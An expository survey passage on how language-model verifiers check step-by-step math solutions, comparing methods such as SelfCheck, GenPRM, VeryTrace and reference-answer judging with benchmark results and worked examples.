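The models of 2023 were poor at checking steps directly. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, cite an earlier finding that GPT-3.5, asked whether whole solutions were correct, accepted all of those from MATH and 98% of those from GSM8K, whether they were right or wrong. They suggest that models see far less checking than solving in their training text, and that a model is likely to repeat its own mistakes when it checks them. Their method therefore turns checking into solving. It uses four separate calls to the model, none of which can see the previous exchanges. Applied to step 2 of the cosine solution, they would go roughly as follows:

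1. *Target extraction.* The model reads the problem and the solution up to step 2, and describes in one sentence what step 2 does: it rewrites cos 208° in terms of a smaller angle.
2. *Information collection.* The model picks out the earlier steps and the parts of the problem that step 2 directly uses. Here it needs only step 1, which ends with cos 208°.
3. *Step regeneration.* The model receives the target and step 1, but not step 2, and carries out the target itself. It gets −cos 28°.
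4. *Result comparison.* The model sees both versions and decides whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related to it. Since −cos 28° is not equal to cos(−28°), it should report a contradiction.

The comparison needs the "not directly related" option because a step can have several correct results. The third call could also have produced cos 152°, which is correct but harder to compare with cos(−28°).

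The regeneration is not completely independent either, because the target comes from a call that was given the step. If the target were "apply cos θ = cos(180° − θ)", the new version would inherit the false identity. Miao and colleagues ask for a single short sentence as the target to reduce this risk. Step 3 passes the check, which fits the definition of the first error, because starting from cos(−28°) gives cos 28°.

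In one of their published examples, the task is to find the area inside the curve formed by the complex numbers *z* for which the real part of 1/*z* is 1/6. The solution correctly reaches 6*x* = *x*² + *y*², then completes the square wrongly and gets a circle of radius 3/2. The regenerated step gives a circle of radius 3, which contradicts the original. The correct area is 9π, four times the solution's answer.

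SelfCheck does not report a location. It combines the results for all steps into a confidence score between 0 and 1. With *c* contradictions and *u* unrelated results, the score is

*w* = 2 / (1 + e^(*c* + 0.3*u*))

A solution scores 1 if every step passes, and a single contradiction lowers the score to 0.54. The cosine solution would keep about half its weight in a vote among several solutions. Miao and colleagues chose this soft penalty because the checks are often wrong.

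They compared several ways of checking with GPT-3.5 on 100 multiple-choice questions from MathQA. Accuracy is the average of the rates at which right and wrong solutions were classified correctly, so guessing would give 50%. Judging the whole solution at once gave 55.0%, and judging each step in a single call gave 57.2%. Selecting the relevant information and then looking for errors directly gave 63.1%, or 64.2% with a worked example in the prompt. The full method reached 66.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from dividing up the task and removing irrelevant text. Hiding the original step added only 2.5 points over the best direct check, and 100 questions are too few for that difference to be strong evidence.

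Weighting votes by SelfCheck's scores also raised accuracy on MathQA from 59.2% to 64.6%, with two GPT-3.5 solutions per question. A perfect checker would have reached 72.4%, because both solutions were wrong on the remaining questions. With GPT-4 as both solver and checker, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 51.3% on MATH but did not improve on GSM8K, where GPT-4 already answered 87% correctly.

Later systems hide different things from the checker. *TIM-PRM* (2025), a verifier for reasoning about images, sends its image-reading tool an open question, such as what shape a graph has, and compares the answer with the step. The question leaves out the step's claim because models tend to confirm claims they are given. Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026), in *Solver Agent*, describe a system for long calculations in theoretical physics. Its step checker sees the claim, but only those earlier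 entries in the argument that the claim cites. It must restate the claim, try to derive it by another route with its own tools, and test special cases. For the cosine identity, testing θ = 0 would be enough, because cos 0° is 1 and cos 180° is −1. Morgensztern and colleagues give no comparison with simpler checks, so it is unclear how much the restricted view helps.

### Writing and running code

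A program can do the arithmetic more reliably than a language model, and its output does not depend on what the model expects. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, trained a process reward model that uses code in this way. For each step of a solution, it goes through the same cycle:

1. The model analyses the step in prose.
2. It writes a Python program to test whatever the program can test.
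3. An interpreter runs the program and adds the output to the text.
4. The model reads the output, may write and run more code, and then judges the step.

The score for step *t* is the probability of "Yes" after all of this:

*r*ₜ = *p*(Yes | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *v*₁ … *v*ₜ, *f*₁ … *f*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the problem plus the earlier steps, *a*ₜ is the step under review, the *v*'s are the analyses and programs the model has written so far, and the *f*'s are those programs' outputs. As in GenRM, the model can repeat the check and average the scores. A step counts as wrong if the average falls below 0.5. For step 2 of the cosine solution, a two-line program would print −0.883 for cos 208° and +0.883 for cos(−28°), and the model would have to explain the difference or reject the step.

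Zhao and colleagues publish a very similar case. The solution simplifies cos 54° cos 4° − cos 36° cos 86° and begins by replacing cos 86° with sin 2°, although cos 86° is actually sin 4°. The model's prose analysis repeats the error, stating that 86° is 90° − 2° and calling the step accurate. The program's output then shows that cos 86° and sin 2° are not equal. The model first attributes this to a possible quirk of the software and runs a numerical comparison, which also finds them unequal. It then considers rounding error, calculates the values as about 0.070 and 0.035, and finally recognizes that 90° − 86° is 4°. The program caught an error that the prose check had missed, but its output helped only because the model eventually accepted it.

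To produce training data, Zhao and colleagues had QwQ-32B write checks of this kind for solutions to MATH problems. They made a second set of labels by having another model complete each solution many times from each step. A step counted as good if the success rate after it was at least 80% of the rate before it. A step that lowered the rate from 50% to 20%, for example, would count as bad. They discarded every solution on which the two sets of labels disagreed, about 51% of the total, and trained on the remaining 23,000 examples.

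### What the code adds to the rationale

Zhao and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on different parts of this data and switched off parts of the check at test time. The table gives localisation F1 on ProcessBench. The versions that write text check each step eight times.

| Training data | Check before the label | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
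| Labels only | none | 63.9 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| Code | code, not run | 67.0 | 70.8 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 64.2 |
| Code | code, run | 70.6 | 76.6 | 67.3 | 63.9 | 69.6 |
| Rationale | rationale | 76.4 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 75.4 | 78.8 |
| Rationale and code | code, not run | 60.1 | 66.7 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 61.5 |
| Rationale and code | code, run | 61.3 | 74.7 | 68.1 | 62.0 | 66.5 |
| Rationale and code | rationale | 78.8 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 79.3 |
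| Rationale and code | rationale and code, not run | 81.0 | 85.1 | 78.1 | 75.5 | 79.9 |
| Rationale and code | rationale and code, run | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 80.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the written rationale. A rationale alone raises the average from 60.0 to 78.8, and adding executed code brings it to 80.5. Running the code adds about 5 points without a rationale (from 64.2 to 69.6, or from 61.5 to 66.5) but only 0.6 with one. The model presumably catches most of the errors that a program would find while writing the rationale, so a case like the one with cos 86° is probably uncommon.

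The gap of nearly 19 points between labels and rationales is somewhat misleading, because repeated checks only help a model whose text varies. With one check per step, the full model scores 75.2, so voting adds about 5 points to its final score. The labels-only version also seems weak for a process reward model that writes no text. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, another such model, scores 73.5 after training on about 344,000 examples, only 1.7 points below the full model with a single check.

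The result in *GenPRM* is still the reverse of the one in *ScalePRM*, where the version trained on labels alone was better at locating errors. *GenPRM* started from models that could already reason at length, whereas *ScalePRM* started from an ordinary instruction-following model. This may explain the difference, but neither paper tested it. The full model's advantage in *GenPRM* is mainly in locating errors. On Omni-MATH, the full model with one check per step located 63.5% of the errors and accepted 77.4% of the correct solutions, compared with 45.5% and 72.6% for the labels-only version.

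### Small verifiers with and without a tool

Code helps more when the verifier is bad at arithmetic. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to verify calculations involving several three-digit numbers. As the calculations got longer, the smaller model became much less accurate, while the larger model's accuracy remained stable. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the decline.

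They then added a tool to verifiers that choose among 64 solutions to a problem. In the first stage, the model turns the calculations in a solution into code, runs it, and uses the output to give the solution a value *f* of 1 or 0. In the second stage, an ordinary verifier gives the solution a score *r*, and the combined score is *f* × *r*. If the program exposed the sign error in the cosine solution, *f* would be 0, so the combined score would be 0 even if *r* were high.

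With the same solutions and second-stage verifier, the tool improved results on MATH-500 for models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters, both for verifiers that write rationales and for those that score steps without text. A 1-billion-parameter verifier that writes rationales did better with the tool than an 8-billion-parameter one did without it. The code added about 611 tokens per solution to the 4,431 that the small verifier already wrote, or 14%, and the advantage remained when Kang and colleagues adjusted for the extra tokens. Part of the advantage may come from adding a second trained check rather than from the tool, since the comparison did not include a first stage without a tool.

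The gains were clearest in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability. The version with the tool did worse in geometry and slightly worse at the highest of the five difficulty levels. The tool can only remove solutions, so if a faulty program rejects a correct solution, the second stage can't bring it back. The benefit also shrank as the second-stage verifier grew, which fits the small effect of running code in *GenPRM*. All of these results concern the answer finally chosen, so they do not show whether the tool helps to locate the error.

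### Translating the solution into checkable steps

GenPRM lets the model decide at each step what to test. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi et al., 2026) instead translates the entire solution into a fixed format that a program can work through from beginning to end. A model first reads only the problem and writes down the given facts, assumptions, constraints and goal. It then reads the solution and translates it. This order makes it harder for the model to leave out a condition that the solution violates.

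Each translated step must list the facts or earlier steps it uses. An ASSUME step takes something from the problem, a COMPUTE step contains an expression to evaluate, a DEDUCE step draws a logical inference, and a CONCLUDE step gives the answer. A program checks that no step refers to a later one, evaluates the expressions in the COMPUTE steps, and tests any constraints written as formulas. A language model checks the assumptions and deductions, any constraints written in words, and whether the conclusion follows.

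The translation determines which errors the program can catch. Step 1 of the cosine solution becomes a COMPUTE step, 568 − 360 = 208, which passes. Step 2 could become another COMPUTE step, 180 − 208 = −28, which also passes because the subtraction is correct. The false claim that the cosine stays the same would then be a DEDUCE step, which a language model would have to judge as it would in an ordinary prose check. But if the first stage had recorded the goal as the formula cos *n*° = cos 568°, the program would insert *n* = 28 at the end and find that the two sides differ. It would reject the solution without showing that the error was in step 2.

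Zhong and colleagues mainly measured whether a model gives better answers when it can revise its solution up to five times in response to these checks. Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking went from solving 25 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME to solving 27 (83.3% to 90.0%). Its success rate in planning a robot's route through a grid rose from 60.3% to 89.3%. Llama-3.3-70B gained more on the AIME, going from 1 problem to 8, but it had help from the stronger Qwen model, which did the translation and checking for both.

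To isolate the effect of the program, Zhong and colleagues replaced its checks on calculations and constraints with checks by a language model. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and how many of the checks the program carried out in the standard version.

| Task | With program checks | Language model only | Calculations checked by program | Constraints checked by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
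| AIME 2025 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.7% | 10.8% |
| Planning, small grid | 98.0 | 99.0 | 62.3% | 43.3% |
| Planning, medium grid | 91.0 | 84.0 | 66.0% | 40.8% |
| Planning, large grid | 82.0 | 77.0 | 71.2% | 35.6% |
| Family relationships | 69.4 | 67.9 | 2.8% | 0.8% |

The program helped with the longer plans, where small errors in position can add up. On the AIME, it made a difference of only two problems. The questions about family relationships gave it almost nothing to calculate, and on these Chain-of-Verification, a simpler method in which the model writes questions to check its own answer, did as well as VeryTrace with the Qwen model (70.3% and 70.0%). Compared with translating everything at once, reading the problem before the solution improved planning from 88.4% to 94.7% and raised the AIME score by one problem, but slightly lowered the score on family relationships.

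VeryTrace's verdicts were also tested directly on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. It judged 89.5% of the solutions correctly, missed 9.7% of the flawed ones and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. That false-alarm rate is high for grade-school problems with mostly simple arithmetic, which suggests that translation or the language model's judgements introduce errors. The results do not include how often VeryTrace identified the right step.

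### What recomputing a step cannot catch

A calculation can be correct and still answer the wrong question. Suppose that a tank holds 120 litres, a pump removes 8 litres a minute and a tap adds 3 litres a minute. A solution that wants to find when the tank will be empty starts with the wrong equation:

120 − 8*t* − 3*t* = 0

It simplifies this to 11*t* = 120 and concludes that *t* ≈ 10.9 minutes. Every calculation after the first line is right, and putting 10.9 back into the equation confirms the result. But the tap adds water, so the equation should have been 120 − 8*t* + 3*t* = 0, which gives *t* = 24. To find the error, a verifier must return to the problem's wording. SelfCheck could do this if it described the target of the first line as "write an equation for the amount of water after *t* minutes". If it described the target as "subtract both flows from 120", it would reproduce the mistake.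 Solving the whole problem again would also expose the wrong answer, unless the verifier misread the problem in the same way.

A missing case is a different problem, because there is no wrong calculation to find. If the cosine problem allowed *n* to go up to 360, both 152 and 208 would be correct. A solution that derived only 152 would pass every numerical check and still be incomplete. A false guess can also pass numerical checks. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41². A program that tested only the first 30 values would support the false claim that the formula always gives a prime.

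These errors are common in the work of stronger solvers. Guo and colleagues classified the flawed solutions in MathOlympiadEval by their main error, which was a logical fallacy in 59.8% of them and guessing in 34.1%. Other errors, including miscalculation, made up about 6%. A verifier that only repeated the arithmetic would therefore miss most of the flaws in these solutions. The solutions came from two reasoning models working on competition problems, so the proportions could be quite different for weaker models or for long numerical work.

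Running a program does not guarantee that it tests the right thing. Morgensztern and colleagues point out that a model can call a tool with the wrong input. For step 2 of the cosine solution, it might check whether cos(180° − 208°) equals cos(−28°). These are equal, but the disputed claim is that cos 208° equals either of them. A faulty program can also lead the model to reject a correct step, such as step 1. Python's cosine function expects radians, so a model that forgets to convert the degrees will get about −0.81 for cos 568° and 0.79 for cos 208°.

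Finally, the checker may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the solution. If it also treats cos θ as equal to cos(180° − θ), it will regenerate step 2 with the same error, and the two versions will match. Using a different model may make this less likely. Miao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each check solutions by GPT-4. On GSM8K, final accuracy was higher with the weaker model, GPT-3.5, as the checker (88.1% compared with 86.9%). They attribute this to the two models making different mistakes. On the harder MATH problems, GPT-4 was the better checker (51.3% compared with 48.9%), presumably because GPT-3.5 could not redo many of the steps correctly.

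## Should a verifier solve the whole problem before judging?

A verifier can also ignore the steps, solve the problem itself and compare final answers. This can expose errors that a check of the arithmetic would miss, such as the wrong sign in the equation for the water tank. But the comparison is reliable only if the verifier's own answer is right. If the verifier is given the right answer instead, it only has to decide whether two answers are the same, which is much easier.

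Neither kind of comparison can detect a wrong step when the final answer is correct, but most of the experiments below count any candidate with a correct final answer as correct.

### A simple model of the comparison

Suppose a problem has one right answer, and the verifier accepts a candidate exactly when the candidate's answer matches its own. Let *g* be the probability that the verifier's answer is right, and let *c* be the probability that a wrong answer from the verifier matches a wrong candidate's answer.

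- If the candidate is right, the verifier accepts it only when its own answer is right too, so it accepts right candidates at rate *g*.
- If the candidate is wrong, the verifier accepts it only when it has made an error that leads to the same answer. This happens with probability (1 − *g*)*c*, so it rejects wrong candidates at rate 1 − (1 − *g*)*c*.

If half the candidates are right, the accuracy of the verdicts is

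accuracy = [*g* + 1 − (1 − *g*)*c*] / 2

The alternative is to read the candidate and judge it directly. Since verifiers that do this tend to be lenient, suppose that one accepts 95% of the right candidates and 60% of the wrong ones. With *c* = 0.3, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, *g* = 0.9 | 90% | 97% | 93.5% |
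| Comparison, *g* = 0.4 | 40% | 82% | 61% |
| Lenient direct judgement | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why solving first can help one verifier and harm another. The weak solver still rejects most wrong candidates, but its main problem is that it also rejects 60% of the right ones. With these numbers, comparison does better than the lenient judgement once *g* exceeds 0.5. If *c* were 0.9, that threshold would rise to about 0.66.

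The model also assumes that the verifier's chance of solving a problem, *g*, is the same whether or not the candidate is right. In practice, solver and verifier both tend to fail on hard problems. Suppose *g* is 0.9 when the candidate is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. Accuracy is then 87.5%, compared with 80.5% for a constant *g* of 0.7. Missed errors rise from 9% to 15% of wrong candidates, but false alarms fall from 30% to 10% of right ones. So it does little harm if solver and verifier fail on the same problems, as long as they arrive at different wrong answers.

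### Solving with the candidate in view

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of reference answers in maths in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They noticed that GPT-4 could accept a wrong answer to an elementary problem that it solved correctly when asked separately. To study this, they had two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, answer 10 maths questions, and showed each pair of answers in both orders, which made 20 judgements per prompt.

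With the default prompt, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 judgements. The number fell to 6 when the prompt included an instruction to solve the problem before grading. It fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate call and its answer was added to the grading prompt as a reference.

Solving first in the same prompt was less reliable because GPT-4 often made the same mistake it was supposed to catch. In terms of the model, seeing the candidate can lower *g* and raise *c*. Regenerating a single step without seeing the original avoids this problem on a smaller scale. The fall from 14 to 3 is large, but with only ten questions, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance.

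### Eleven verifiers on 21 tasks

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 21 tasks and 11 verifiers, including Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large 2. Fourteen of the tasks were subjects in MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, three were sets of grade-school maths problems, and four involved choosing the better of two chat replies. Three mostly weaker models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, answered 100 questions per task, and the verifiers judged each answer correct or incorrect.

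In the baseline for MMLU Pro and the maths problems, the verifier saw the candidate's answer and was told to solve the problem independently before judging. In the other condition, it had already answered the question in a separate call, and the prompt included that answer as a reference. The experiment therefore compares two ways of solving first, rather than solving first with judging directly.

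With the baseline prompt, every verifier accepted more answers than were right. The excess was 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU Pro and 1 to 7 points on GSM8K, where most answers were right anyway.

On MMLU Pro, the verifiers' F1 for recognising right answers was between 86 and 91 on questions they had answered correctly themselves, and between 33 and 55 on the others. Knowing the answer may not explain this gap, because the questions a verifier can answer are mostly easier ones, which the candidate usually gets right too. A lenient verifier scores well on those questions even if it doesn't know the answers.

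To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. For each question, let *G* be 1 if the verifier answers it correctly, *J* be 1 if its verdict is right, and *A* be 1 if the candidate is right (otherwise each is 0). With *r* for an ordinary correlation between two of these, the partial correlation is

*r*(*G*, *J* | *A*) = [*r*(*G*, *J*) − *r*(*G*, *A*) *r*(*J*, *A*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*G*, *A*)²)(1 − *r*(*J*, *A*)²)]

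This measures how closely solving and judging are related when the candidate's correctness is held fixed. It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 pairings of 11 verifiers with three representative datasets, and it never reached 0.5. Whether a verifier could solve a problem was thus a poor predictor of whether it would judge an answer correctly, even though the prompt told it to solve the problem first.

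When verifiers had their own answer as a reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. This mainly shows that the verifiers used the reference. If a verifier simply compares answers, it judges a correct candidate correctly exactly when its own answer is correct, so the correlation would be strong even if the verdicts had become less accurate overall.

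Whether they became less accurate depended on how well the verifier could solve the problems. On MMLU Pro, the reference improved F1 only for verifiers whose own accuracy was above about 50%. The illustration above happens to have the same break-even point, but a different *c* or a less lenient baseline would change it. Lin and colleagues also expect the threshold to vary between datasets.

Judging improved mainly on wrong candidates for questions that the verifier had answered correctly. For these, F1 on MMLU Pro was 0.78 to 0.97 with the reference and 0.46 to 0.75 without it. When the verifier's own answer was wrong, judging got worse, because the verifier could reject a correct candidate for disagreeing with the wrong reference. The evidence for mathematics is weaker because the stronger verifiers got so few GSM8K problems wrong that the harm from a wrong reference is hard to measure.

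### Being given the right answer

Supplying the right answer sets *g* to 1, so the model predicts perfect accuracy. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests how close verifiers come to this. The benchmark has 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one right and one wrong response, and at least two people checked every label. The answers are split equally among numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice selections and short texts. The table shows, for some of the verifiers, the percentage of responses each judged correctly.

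| Verifier | With the right answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.8 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2 | 44.5 |

A 4-billion-parameter model given the right answer judged more accurately than a 235-billion-parameter model without it. The smallest Llama model gained nothing from the answer, so a verifier needs some ability even to compare answers. These results do not show how much a verifier would gain from producing its own answer. If it answered some of the questions wrongly, it could get only part of the benefit of being given the right answers.

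When verifiers have a known answer, their remaining errors are mostly failures to recognise equivalent answers. They often rejected responses that listed the right values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. GPT-4o correctly judged 94.8% of numerical answers, 87.1% of those with several values, and 78.1% of equations. In the model, these matching errors would lower accuracy even when *g* is 1, and they affect self-produced answers in the same way.

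Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong verifiers had split three to two. The best verifiers reached 87.9% on it, while GPT-4o fell to 72.6%. Since 709 of the responses were wrong, a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. The set exaggerates how often matching fails in ordinary use, because it contains only disputed cases, but it shows that verifiers can misjudge a response even when they are given the correct answer.

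### When the verifier disagrees with the reference

A supplied answer also helps only if the verifier accepts it as the standard. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 verifiers in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing the true reference answers to factual questions with false ones. For a question about goalkeepers whose original answer was Gianluigi Buffon, the false reference might be another goalkeeper, such as Jens Lehmann, or a random person who had never played football. The verifier had to judge each response against the reference it received, so a response naming Lehmann was correct if the reference was Lehmann.

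Some verifiers largely failed to judge by the reference answer when it was false. With random replacements for the reference answers on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The largest losses came when the verifier rejected a candidate that contained the same false answer as the reference. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%.

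Written reasoning doesn't always help. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before judging these science questions, its loss grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random replacements but shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning about an absurd reference gives the model more opportunity to rely on what it learned in training.

In one condition, when a verifier had answered a question wrongly, the team used that wrong answer as the reference. The verifiers followed these references almost as reliably as the true ones. So a verifier's resistance to false references offers little protection against its own mistakes, since it already treats those answers as correct.

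These were factual questions with deliberately false references, and a person might reasonably object to such references too. A mathematical verifier can also work through the problem and find that an unexpected answer is correct. But the results suggest that on hard problems, a verifier confident in its own wrong answer may reject a correct candidate even when the reference answer supports it.

### Correcting the candidate's own solution

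Knowing the right answer helps less with finding the error, and the ScalePRM experiments showed that it can bias the labels on individual steps. A full reference solution gives the verifier more to compare against, but its steps may not correspond to those in the candidate's solution.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) gives the example of a space station made of three identical cylinders. It has 72 rooms, and each cylinder contains 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens. The reference solution divides 72 by 3, subtracts 19 from 24 to get 5 kitchens per cylinder, and multiplies by 3 to get 15 kitchens in total. The student instead calls the number of kitchens per cylinder *x*, solves 57 + 3*x* = 72, and gets *x* = 5. In the sixth and last step, the student gives 5 as the number of kitchens in the whole station. Every earlier step is right, but hardly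 any of them resemble the reference's steps.

Their method has the model rewrite the student's solution with as few changes as possible, using the reference solution as a guide. In this example, the corrected version keeps the first five steps and changes the sixth to 3 × 5 = 15. The model then receives both versions and identifies the first wrong step. For the cosine solution, a good correction would keep steps 0 and 1 and change step 2 to cos 208° = −cos 28°, so the two versions would first differ at the first error.

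The team tested six models on 1,002 flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 flawed solutions from PRM800K. The table shows how often five of the models correctly identified the faulty step.

| Model | Grade school: no reference | Reference solution | Corrected solution | PRM800K: no reference | Reference solution | Corrected solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
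| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

For most models, the correction helped more than the reference solution alone, especially on the longer PRM800K solutions. LearnLM, a model built for teaching, gained little from it. Even with a correction, the best models missed the exact step in about half of the PRM800K solutions. Part of the improvement may come from the extra call, in which the model works through the student's solution before naming a step.

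Qwen2.5-72B-Math did badly because its corrections were often wrong. In one problem, James is 30, and in five years Matt will be twice James's age. The student calls Matt's present age *x* and writes 2(*x* + 5) = 35, which puts the factor of 2 on the wrong side. The model changed this to an equivalent equation, *x* + 5 = 35/2, and then made further mistakes until it reached the known answer, 65. It solved the same problem correctly when it worked alone. In a sample the team checked by hand, about 70% of its corrections were right, compared with over 93% for most of the other models.

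Across models and prompts, Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a problem and locating the error in a solution to it. *Do Before You Judge* also found a weak link between solving and judging. Srivatsa and colleagues didn't measure verdicts, however, because every solution contained an error and the models only had to locate it. Their method also needs a reference solution. Without one, a verifier would have to write the correction from its own understanding of the problem, and its own wrong answer could again mislead it.

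### Shared errors between solver and verifier

The other quantity in the model, *c*, is harder to measure for free-form maths. For multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, models agreed more often than that, and two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

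*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. With *c* = 0.87 in the simple model, a verifier with *g* = 0.9 would still judge about 91% of candidates correctly, but one with *g* = 0.4 would judge only 44% correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Accidental agreement is rarer on maths problems with free-form answers because there are far more possible wrong answers, but a common mistake can still lead two models to the same number.

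Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied how such similarities affect how useful verdicts are. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks covering maths, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. Each verifier judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. It could see the candidate solution while it wrote out its reasoning, and then it gave its verdict.

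Their main measure assumes that a solver keeps producing solutions until the verifier accepts one. If the solver is right with probability *s*, and the verifier accepts right solutions at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*, the share of accepted solutions that are right is

precision = *st* / [*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*]

The *verifier gain* is this precision minus *s*. In tests of the procedure with up to ten attempts per problem, the gain predicted the actual improvement well.

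This measure changes the ranking in the earlier illustration with *s* = 0.5. The lenient verifier has a precision of 61%, a gain of 11 points. Comparison with *g* = 0.4 has a precision of 69%, a gain of 19 points, although its verdicts are less accurate. Its many false alarms only make the solver try again, so the solver needs about 3.4 attempts per accepted solution, compared with 1.3 for the lenient verifier. Retrying helps only if the verifier solves the problem afresh each time. If the verifier keeps comparing with one stored wrong answer, the solver will continue until it produces that answer.

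In the experiments, gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other model families. Stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Training for reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' own accuracy by 35.4% on average and made them more useful for checking other families' solutions, but less useful for checking their own.

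Lu and colleagues tested whether similarity mattered by turning solutions into numerical representations of their meaning and measuring how close each solver's were to the verifier's. The 12 models formed 24 solver-verifier pairs within families and 108 across them. In both groups, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. A second measure, based on how predictable the solver's text was to the verifier, gave the same result for pairs from different families.

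Shared mistakes could explain this pattern, but a verifier may also accept reasoning because it looks familiar, even if the verifier would not have made the mistake itself. The study can't separate these explanations because the verifiers did not answer the problems before seeing the candidates.

Another reason reasoning models gain little from checking themselves is that they may have already reviewed their work while solving the problem, so the mistakes that remain are probably ones they have trouble detecting. Lu and colleagues searched the original solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The search is crude, since "wait" doesn't always introduce a real check.

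### When another answer is more useful than a verdict

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku grid just by inspecting the rows, columns and boxes. Solving the puzzle first would waste effort, and if the puzzle had several valid solutions, a verifier that compared the grid with its own solution could reject a correct one. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification on Sudoku, logic problems and mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

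If the verifier solves the problem anyway, its answer can also count as a vote. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave verifiers two candidate answers to maths problems and asked whether both, one or neither was right. The four strongest verifiers recognised more than 95% of cases where both were right, but had the most difficulty when both were wrong. When exactly one was right, the best verifier identified it in about 80% of cases on the MATH benchmark.

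The team then compared each verifier's choices with a majority vote among the two candidates and the verifier's own answer. None of the four strongest verifiers beat the vote on average. Choosing between the candidates improved little on the better of the two models that wrote them, with average gains of 0.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.9 for Qwen2.5-14B. These verifiers did not have their own answers as references, and having them might have improved their choices. Voting also avoids one risk of comparison, because a verifier's wrong answer can't overrule two candidates that agree on the right one.

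## How does a verifier find the first wrong step?

To find the first wrong step, a verifier has to work through the solution, because comparing final answers doesn't show where the error is. It can read the whole solution once, check the steps one at a time, check each step against only the earlier results it uses, or repeat the search until its answer stops changing. A verifier usually finds more errors when it divides the work than when it reads the solution once, but dividing the work takes more computation and can lead it to reject more correct solutions.

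### Reading the solution once

The standard ProcessBench prompt has the model read a solution once. The model typically comments on each step in turn, then gives the index of the first error.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, looked at errors that Qwen3-8B had missed as a verifier and found that some of its comments repeated the solution's wrong values instead of recalculating them. For example, one solution simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44 instead of *x* + 59, and the verifier accepted the step.

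Long solutions make this problem worse. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with triangles of numbers. Each triangle starts with a row of four-digit numbers, and adding each pair of neighbours gives the next row, until one number is left. Eight starting numbers require 28 sums. In about half of the triangles, a program changed one digit in one of the sums, and the later sums used the altered number. The table compares the localisation F1 of a single reading with that of a separate check of each sum.

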